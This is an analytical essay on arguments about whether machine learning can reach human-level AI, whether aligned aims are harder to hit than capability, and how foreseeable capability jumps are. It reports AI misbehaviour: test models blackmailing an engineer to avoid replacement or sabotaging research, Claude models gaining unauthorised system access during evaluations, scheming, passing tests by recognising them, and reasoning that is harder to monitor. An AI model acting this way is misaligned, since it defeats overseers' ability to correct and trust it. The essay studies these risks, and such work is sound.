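"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. She has samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her conditions are much better than any real engineer's. The samples contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows a suitable program exists.

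The standard she has to meet is also very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a person might show in situation s. Her program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If two behaviours out of eight would be human-like, picking at random works 25 percent of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, provided it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, a score of 25.01 percent would do. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

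To show that it is hard, they connect it to a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples, each a string of n bits followed by a single bit. It is promised that either some fast program below a given size predicts the last bit perfectly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and it has to say which is true.

The two cases are almost as different as they can be, but they can be hard to tell apart because a short secret rule can produce outputs that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Encryption works this way. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can reliably distinguish the two cases, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

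The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each final bit as a behaviour.
3. Run it many times and test every resulting program on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

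If a perfect program exists, the method should find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs. If no program beats chance, testing will show that too. Distinguishing a program that is right 51 percent of the time from random guessing takes roughly 10,000 samples, which is feasible. Dr. Ingenia could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method can't exist.

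Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys" that seem human only because people don't test them hard enough. They think building a mind piece by piece would also fail, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to make the whole.

### Whether human behaviour is as hard as a secret code

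Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on samples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to samples from any source that a fast program could imitate, including secret codes. A method could be excellent at learning what people do but useless at breaking codes, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

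The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

The proof uses no facts specific to human behaviour, so the same steps would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which networks have done successfully since 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey. A defender might answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, whereas ImageNet is a single finite task. But human behaviour is also one particular source of data, and nobody has shown that it is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

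According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, because a fast process must be able to generate the samples. The proof does have this condition, and human behavior would meet it if thinking is a fast computation. But the condition excludes very little, since it still allows data in which people constantly produce ungrammatical gibberish or play chess ignoring the rules.

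Another possible repair to the proof is to argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because someone with a pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy describes a person who encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers. No learner could predict the output without the list, but the person's colleagues couldn't either, so a machine that failed at this would be no less intelligent than they are. The task might become easy if the data included the person's working.

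A sound version of the proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour, as convolutions suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that such behaviour can be learned. It might still be too hard to learn, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) repeats the original conclusion for psychologists and adds that the Sun will die out before anyone creates a general intelligence by machine learning. It relies on the 2024 proof and doesn't discuss the objection to it. It also offers some separate evidence. Researchers who analyse existing models of abilities such as reasoning or planning find them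 either fast but limited to a narrow range of situations, or general but far too slow.

This is a puzzle about how people think, and it is an argument against human-level machine intelligence only if brains can get around the difficulty in some way that machines can't. People reason and plan well enough in a few seconds, so they must be approximating or meeting mostly easy cases, and a trained network could do the same.

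The existence of people is a further difficulty for the theorem's supporters. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can produce a human-level mind quickly, then either evolution was exponentially lucky or the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because evolution had billions of years and never had to learn human behaviour from samples, which is the problem the theorem addresses. But the argument is a fair objection to the broader claim that making a human-level mind is intractable by any route.

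### What hardness means in practice

Even a correct proof of this type would not settle how hard the problem is for engineers in practice. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems (P ≠ NP). The Ingenia theorem relies on the slightly stronger assumption that no fast method exists even if it can use randomness.

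These are statements about the worst case as inputs grow. An NP-hard problem can have a vast number of easy instances. Each condition in a 3-SAT puzzle can involve up to three variables, which makes the problem NP-hard, but if every condition happens to involve only two, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly at any size. Chip designers routinely solve such puzzles with huge numbers of variables, because the puzzles in their work have structure. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern fully general solutions as inputs grow without bound. That goes too far, since encryption makes practical use of hardness, but the post is right that a worst-case theorem is not a practical guide to what one system will do.

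Hardness proofs also leave open how quickly the difficulty grows. People often take "NP-hard" to mean "takes exponential time", and a common justification was the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, which OpenAI's AI has now refuted. P versus NP is still open, so NP-hard problems may well have no polynomial-time algorithm, but a running time can be slower than polynomial and still far faster than exponential. For example, when n = 900, 2^n is about 10^271 steps, which no computer will ever perform, while 2^√n is about a billion, which a laptop can manage in seconds. The new 3-SAT algorithms may be much closer to the first figure than the second, and at larger sizes even 2^√n steps become infeasible. The refutation doesn't affect the logic of the Ingenia theorem, but it weakens the inference that an NP-hard problem must take an astronomical number of steps.

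Practical experience has also diverged from the formal theory. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances are already delivering most of the benefits people had expected if P equaled NP. Problems that people find hard are also not necessarily hard in the formal sense. In Scientific American, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that a reputation for difficulty can put experts off a problem that has an easy solution, and he expects language models to find more such solutions.

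### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion to van Rooij's group, who argue that the search would take too long, but for a different reason. They think a learner would have to model a human being in a changing world, which has no stable pattern for any mathematical model to capture.

Their central concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate its absence with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which the average over many players is a poor guide to what happens to one. In each round, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But the wealth of a player who wins as often as they lose is multiplied by 1.5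 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

They argue that machine learning depends on averages of this sort. Training reduces the average error on a sample of data, and the mathematical guarantee that a model will do well on new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history. So the distribution a model meets in use will always differ from the one it trained on, and no sample of past human behaviour can represent the future.

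The gamble is weak support for this conclusion, because it is non-ergodic and yet very easy to learn. A program that recorded the ratio of each player's wealth from one round to the next would soon discover the two multipliers and that the coin is fair, which is all there is to know about the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than real complex systems. But then their argument must depend on something other than non-ergodicity, namely the claim that human life lacks regularities that carry over to new situations.

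The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible. A model trained on text up to a certain date can explain a joke written the next day, although no theorem guarantees that it will. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are materialists, so they agree that a physical system can respond this way.

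A natural reply is that engineers could, in principle, simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this would require the exact starting state of around 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure, and that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path through an unpredictable world. The first point is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. The second is where the argument goes wrong, because a simulation doesn't have to predict what the original will do to be as intelligent. A perfect simulation of a great physicist would still be a great physicist, even though its thoughts would soon diverge from the original's as the two had different experiences.

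Predicting people and being intelligent are different targets. A chess program beats every human player without modelling how any of them thinks. A superintelligence has to outperform people at intellectual work, and most of that work doesn't require knowing what a particular human would have done. The same distinction limits what the Ingenia theorem shows, because the theorem defines success as behaving as a person might. Modelling people would matter for some jobs, such as negotiation, but even the best negotiators predict other people only roughly.

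### Benchmarks and proofs

Landgrebe and Smith expect their opponents to rely on test scores, and much of their criticism of the tests is sound. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built partly from private code, when it was released, compared with over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is partly because the newer problems are longer and harder.

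Some of these faults would have lowered the models' scores, because many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a broken test can't show that an ability is missing, and that models keep improving on tests designed to prevent leaks.

Machine-checked proofs avoid most of these problems. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a confident tone doesn't affect a proof checker. The same goes for a counterexample that anyone can verify with algebra. The Conversation's *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes one that an AI system found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is remarkably simple, and the hard part seems to have been finding a good way to search an enormous space of possible maps. Such results count against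 Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that rigorous tests will show models unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material, because a new proof or counterexample is such a sequence.

They could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations can describe, and that they never doubted computers could handle those. That would preserve the argument for dialogue, politics and other open-ended parts of life, where no checker exists and conditions keep shifting. But it would be a large concession, because it allows that a machine could surpass people in mathematics and anything else with firm rules. They also say that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the skill people use without being aware of it. But people learn such skills mainly by practising rather than from written descriptions, and a machine can also generate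 data by practising, wherever it can try something and find out whether it worked.

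## Whether safe aims are a narrower target than capability

A machine that learns by practising needs a signal of whether each attempt worked. Developers can usually provide one for a skill, such as writing a program that runs. It's harder to provide one for a system's aims, meaning the outcomes it tends to bring about across many situations, including untested ones. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims could be a disaster even if its abilities were exactly what its builders wanted.

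Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a superintelligent system, and q the chance that such a system has acceptable aims. The chance of getting both is p × q. If ordinary training makes p large, that chance depends mostly on q. Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people intend, disagree widely about q.

### The counting argument about aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put q close to zero. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026). On the podcast Hard Fork, Yudkowsky spoke of a "narrow target". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

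1. Many different sets of aims would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Very few of them would have good results if a superintelligent system pursued them.
3. Training rewards good behaviour, whichever aims produce it.

Therefore, a superintelligent system will probably have bad aims.

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the first premise with a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. All of these preferences produce a red barn, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer system that could change its surroundings.

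The usual reason for the second premise is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and control. Grace (2022) explains this step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before criticising it. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them. A superintelligent system could therefore conflict with people without bearing them ill will. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, that human extinction "would be a side effect".

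The case for the third premise rests partly on evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. Natural selection produced a mixture of drives that led to reproduction in the conditions our ancestors lived in. When conditions changed, those drives no longer led to reproduction as reliably. People still have children, but they also invented contraception, and few men try to donate to sperm banks.

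The blogger segyges compares all this to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have evolved, which treats a long process of selection as one random draw. The comparison fits some of Yudkowsky's older writing well. In 2008 he pointed out that any generalisation about all the minds a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That number is irrelevant to both p and q. The barn argument is harder to dismiss, because it covers only the aims that would survive training.

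### Aiming at the target

The philosopher William MacAskill objected that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this reveals little about his chances when he aims. Rogero (2025), in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*, accepts the comparison up to a point. He says that predicting whether a shot will hit requires knowing how hard the target is to hit and how well the shooter can aim. He compares the AI companies' task to hitting the Moon with a rocket. A rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss it, and small steering thrusters won't help if nobody has worked out orbital mechanics. He thinks there is no equivalent theory for an AI's aims, and that nobody knows precisely where the target is.

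Rogero is right that aiming at a target doesn't guarantee hitting it. But his comparison assumes that giving an AI acceptable aims is as hard as reaching the Moon, which is the point in dispute. Engineers have also often succeeded without a precise theory, as the Wright brothers did with their wings.

Critics of the counting argument add that developers build and select their models. Segyges notes that developers start from human writing and earlier models, so they are searching near things that already exist. Developers also wouldn't release a model that insulted every customer. This is a good reason to think that the aims of trained systems are far from random. It doesn't fully answer the barn argument, though, because developers select for behaviour, so they can't favour one set of aims over another if both lead to the same behaviour in every test.

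### Would the same counting rule out learning?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) tried to refute the argument by applying it to something researchers can check. They were responding most directly to researcher Joe Carlsmith's version, which is about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In Carlsmith's version, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers and, other things equal, training should produce one.

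Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific functions, but one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new data. So there are "more" networks that memorize, and training should produce one.

A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all the examples, and almost all of those give the wrong sum for nearly every other pair. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

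Networks that generalize badly exist, and they can be close in weight space to ones that generalize well. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53 percent right on new data, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 percent, although it passed near many of the bad ones along the way.

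In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope conclude that people shouldn't treat outcomes as equally likely just because they can list them. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Some readers replied that a counting argument can still work if it weights the options properly. Simple functions take up more of parameter space than complicated ones (the idea behind the volume hypothesis), so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it may still predict bad aims, because the simplest goals aren't the ones people want. This reply seems sound, but its conclusion now depends mostly on the weighting, and nobody knows how training weights different aims in a superintelligent system.

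A more damaging reply to the parody is that good results on new examples are evidence of a system's ability but may be hardly any evidence of its aims. Testing a network on new sums reveals whether it has merely memorized the old ones. But a system that understood it was in training could give the right answers whatever its aims, because doing so would help it achieve them later.

Belrose and Pope would reject the idea that an AI stores a goal in one place and a general ability to pursue goals in another. They think that AI systems learn a collection of habits, and that a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. If so, a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet has good aims in every sense that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a mess of drives rather than a single goal. The two pairs disagree about what happens when a system meets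 situations unlike any in its training, and answering the philosophical question of what a goal is can't settle that.

A small experiment gives some support to each side. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin, which is a simple example of the barn problem. But when the researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to get the coin, even though many odd rules would have fitted those games too. Somebody did have to notice the problem first, which was easy because the AI ran straight past the coin.

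So rarity alone is no more reason to doubt that training can produce good aims than to doubt that it can produce capability. Both depend on how strongly training favours the right designs. Anyone who thinks training works for capability but fails for aims needs to explain the difference.

### How large the target is

Grace doubts that acceptable aims are a much smaller target than capability. People disagree about what is valuable, even after long reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. An AI whose aims fell inside that region might produce a future no worse than one shaped by some other person. The outcome then depends on whether the distance between the intended aims and the learned ones, which she calls d, is small enough, and nobody knows how small it has to be.

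Grace thinks d could be very small. Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because a future designed without one element of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. Grace replies that a face without a nose isn't much of a face either. A person drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never do. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended aims, since its real aims could be arbitrarily far from those.

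The comparison with faces is also weak because a face generator only has to produce typical faces, whereas a superintelligent system might search very hard for the outcome that scores best by its own standards. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an imaginary hospital program, in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that with enough plans to choose from, the second program might pick one that tells staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate.

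The example supports their claim that more search needn't lead to scheming. But the hospital would still have a useless program, because a hard search exploits errors that wouldn't matter in a typical plan. The acceptable value of d may therefore shrink as a system becomes more capable. It would shrink less for a system that didn't push any one standard to its extreme, and Grace argues that customers would often prefer such systems because they are more predictable.

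### Feedback on aims

Developers also get clearer feedback on capability than on aims. A proof checker can show whether a proof is valid, but developers mostly have to judge a system's aims from its behaviour, which they have trained to look good.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a language model's claim to be friendly is little evidence that it is, because its developers trained it until it said so. They also point out that ChatGPT has fed some users' delusions even though it can explain why that is harmful, so knowing what people consider good evidently isn't enough to make a model do it.

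Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model has good aims if models with bad aims often pass too. Suppose a new model is equally likely to have good or bad aims, and models with good aims always pass. If models with bad aims pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the new model has good aims from 50 to 91 percent. If they usually recognise the test and pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51 percent.

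Developers can get better evidence by reading a model's written reasoning or examining its internal signals. Written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internals, has shifted towards catching bad behaviour that a model's words don't reveal.

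Developers do get some feedback on alignment, though it is poor. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had set Claude to work on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating privacy, by training other models and measuring the results. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the scores without making the models less capable. So when people can measure a failure, developers can try fixes and see whether the score improves. But Anthropic also acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging, and a model with a low rate of known failures may still have bad aims.

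### Retries

People working on capability can try again after a failure for as long as they have the money, as Demski pointed out. A failed training run teaches its builders something, whereas a superintelligent system with bad aims might prevent anyone from correcting it. Steven Adler's review of the book compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions before the craft arrives, which may be why the Mars Polar Lander was lost. The comparison is imperfect because a space agency can pay for another attempt.

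The odds are very different when every attempt has to succeed rather than just one. If each of 20 attempts has a 10 percent chance of producing a capable system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 - 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Now suppose that laboratories build 20 superintelligent systems, each with a 90 percent chance of having acceptable aims, and that a single bad one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all 20 have acceptable aims is 0.9^20, or 12 percent.

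This calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Laboratories copy one another, so their systems would tend to be good or bad together, and an early system with good aims might help stop a later one with bad aims. The calculation also treats every failure as final, but today's models fail quite often and developers correct them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from correctable failures will still apply once failures can no longer be corrected. Rogero thinks that point may come when AI systems do essentially all AI research themselves. From then on, he expects earlier work to determine most of what happens. He compares relying on later corrections to launching a rocket before working out where it should go.

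MacAskill asks why anyone should be so confident that work done before then, including work by AI systems, will be insufficient. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a related argument in *Alignment is not solved* that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of human ability. He thinks such a researcher is in sight. It would help a great deal if it were trustworthy and people could check its results. Otherwise it would have the same feedback problem as the people it replaced.

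### How far alignment training carries over

Researchers can test some of this on current models by training them in one kind of situation and examining them in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios in which a model has a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

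Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
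| An AI advises people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations much like the test, had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set but used about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 percent.

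Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of which were written to resemble the test. The documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments, and the benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly, and that better stories change what it falls back on.

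These results are strong evidence that training can shape behaviour it doesn't directly reward. If a model learned only to handle the situations it had practised, training on advice about other people's dilemmas shouldn't have stopped it from blackmailing anyone.

The same experiments show how developers could mistake a good test score for good behavior in general. Training on situations like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

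Even the better methods left gaps. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to predict how its training will affect future models' alignment. This suggests developers can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over.

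Failures have also occurred outside fictional tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The evaluators had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

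Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Both views seem reasonable. The evidence makes it hard to believe that q is close to zero for systems like today's, but Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models and don't know how well their methods will scale.

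An accidental success would make that uncertainty worse. Builders who didn't understand how their system worked could confirm its abilities from its results, but they would have no comparable check on its aims. If they also hadn't foreseen the success, they would have chosen their alignment training and tests for a much weaker system. A company that expected a slightly better coding assistant would probably have checked whether it cheats on programming tasks, but might never have asked how it would behave if nobody could switch it off.

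## How likely unforeseen success is

How likely developers are to build superintelligence without expecting to depends on how well they can judge a system before they have built it.

A success is unforeseen if its builders gave it a low probability shortly beforehand. Testing for this requires definite thresholds, so suppose "low" means under 5 percent and "shortly" means a month. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive within ten years but has no idea when would give each month a chance of about 0.8 percent, and would count as surprised whenever it came. It's more useful to ask the developers of a particular model, before its first test results come in, how likely it is to be superintelligent. If they wrote down an answer before every major training run, nobody could claim afterwards to have known all along. Good forecasters would still be surprised sometimes, because events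 that they correctly give a 4 percent chance do happen about 4 percent of the time.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

History gives a rough idea of how often a technology leaps ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 today would be 100 years' worth of progress in five years, or a 95-year jump.

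Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. But many of the trends were too noisy or patchy for these counts to mean much, and only ten events clearly caused a jump of over a century. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of such a jump, or roughly 1 percent per decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

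Some of the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) involved a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. When planes gained the range to do so in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of a ship, so 16 years of fairly steady progress appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once.

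Nuclear weapons combined a threshold (the critical mass) with newly discovered physics and enormous spending. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other jumps happened mostly because somebody wanted them. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years.

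The rate of large jumps overstates the rate of large surprises, because few of these jumps surprised the people who made them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel planned the size of his ship, and the US government wouldn't have spent the equivalent of $23 billion on a bomb that it thought had almost no chance of working. The clearest unforeseen success among the ten was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new material was found to superconduct at over 90.

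In another respect, a century is too strict a standard for AI. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a century of progress would be a factor of 10^100. A jump of two or three years' progress could be enough to surprise a company, but AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. It found none in the two AI trends it examined, chess program ratings and error rates in the ImageNet contest. But one chess program was four years ahead of the trend in 2008, and AlexNet, whose ImageNet victory in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead.

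Jumps were much more common in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This may be because jumps are rarer where more people work directly on the thing being measured, though Grace raises this only as a question. If so, progress in AI is more likely to be gradual, since companies compete on capability and have good reason to take the small improvements first.

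### Whether general intelligence would be different

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews 11 reasons to expect a jump in AI progress near general intelligence. It finds none of them convincing but leaves the question open.

Humans differ only slightly from other apes biologically but have been vastly more successful, so a small improvement in AI might also bring a huge gain. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or engineering, whereas AI developers are aiming for it, so they should get a slightly worse AI scientist before a better one. Much of human success may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than from individual brains.

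Another reason is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea, and finding it could take AI most of the way in a single step. The reply is that people have invented many simple things, and sudden jumps in progress have still been rare. That seems a fair starting point, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who already has reason to think a single idea is missing, as Deutsch does.

A third argument is that software is easy to copy, so once one general intelligence existed, there could soon be millions. But if almost-working designs come first, as Shah argued, there would already be millions of copies of a slightly worse system.

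Thresholds are harder to dismiss. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun's value for money wouldn't jump, though the bullets' speed might. This also suggests that the builders would foresee the jump, because they would be spending the money to cause it.

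The argument about uneven skills involves a threshold that developers could more easily miss. A machine has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. People can usually use some of the machine's strengths earlier, as drivers do with satellite navigation, but not all of them. A computer's speed is of little use to a human driver if the computer can't yet drive safely. Similarly, an AI scientist that worked 100 times faster than a person but made a fatal mistake in every project would be of little use until somebody fixed the mistakes, and then it would be extremely useful.

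Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, but that later versions improve very fast. He hasn't checked this rigorously. If AI follows this pattern, developers would get a warning before superintelligence, but perhaps not much time to act on it.

### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

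Developers can use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss quite accurately from smaller models. The model's abilities are harder to predict, partly because loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, while a particular ability may depend on a tiny part of that text.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, on which models do no better than chance up to a certain size, and then much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, and the jumps disappeared when researchers used smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct token.

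Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model at the first level would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such questions, and so would a model that couldn't do the task at all. Developers who looked only at final answers would see no improvement for a long time and then a rapid rise. If they graded each step, they could see it from the beginning.

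Schaeffer's point means these surprises can be avoided, but they are still real. Nobody can use a proof with one false step, so exact match is often the score that matters. Developers also have to think of an ability before they can measure partial progress towards it. Some of the jumps may also be genuine. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites evidence that certain abilities appear only when a model's loss falls below a threshold.

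Researchers have had some success predicting test scores. According to the same paper, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. Performance on individual problems was less regular and could get worse as models grew, even while the average improved. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from the computing power used in training and the amount of text supplied with a question. It reports accurate predictions for two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights.

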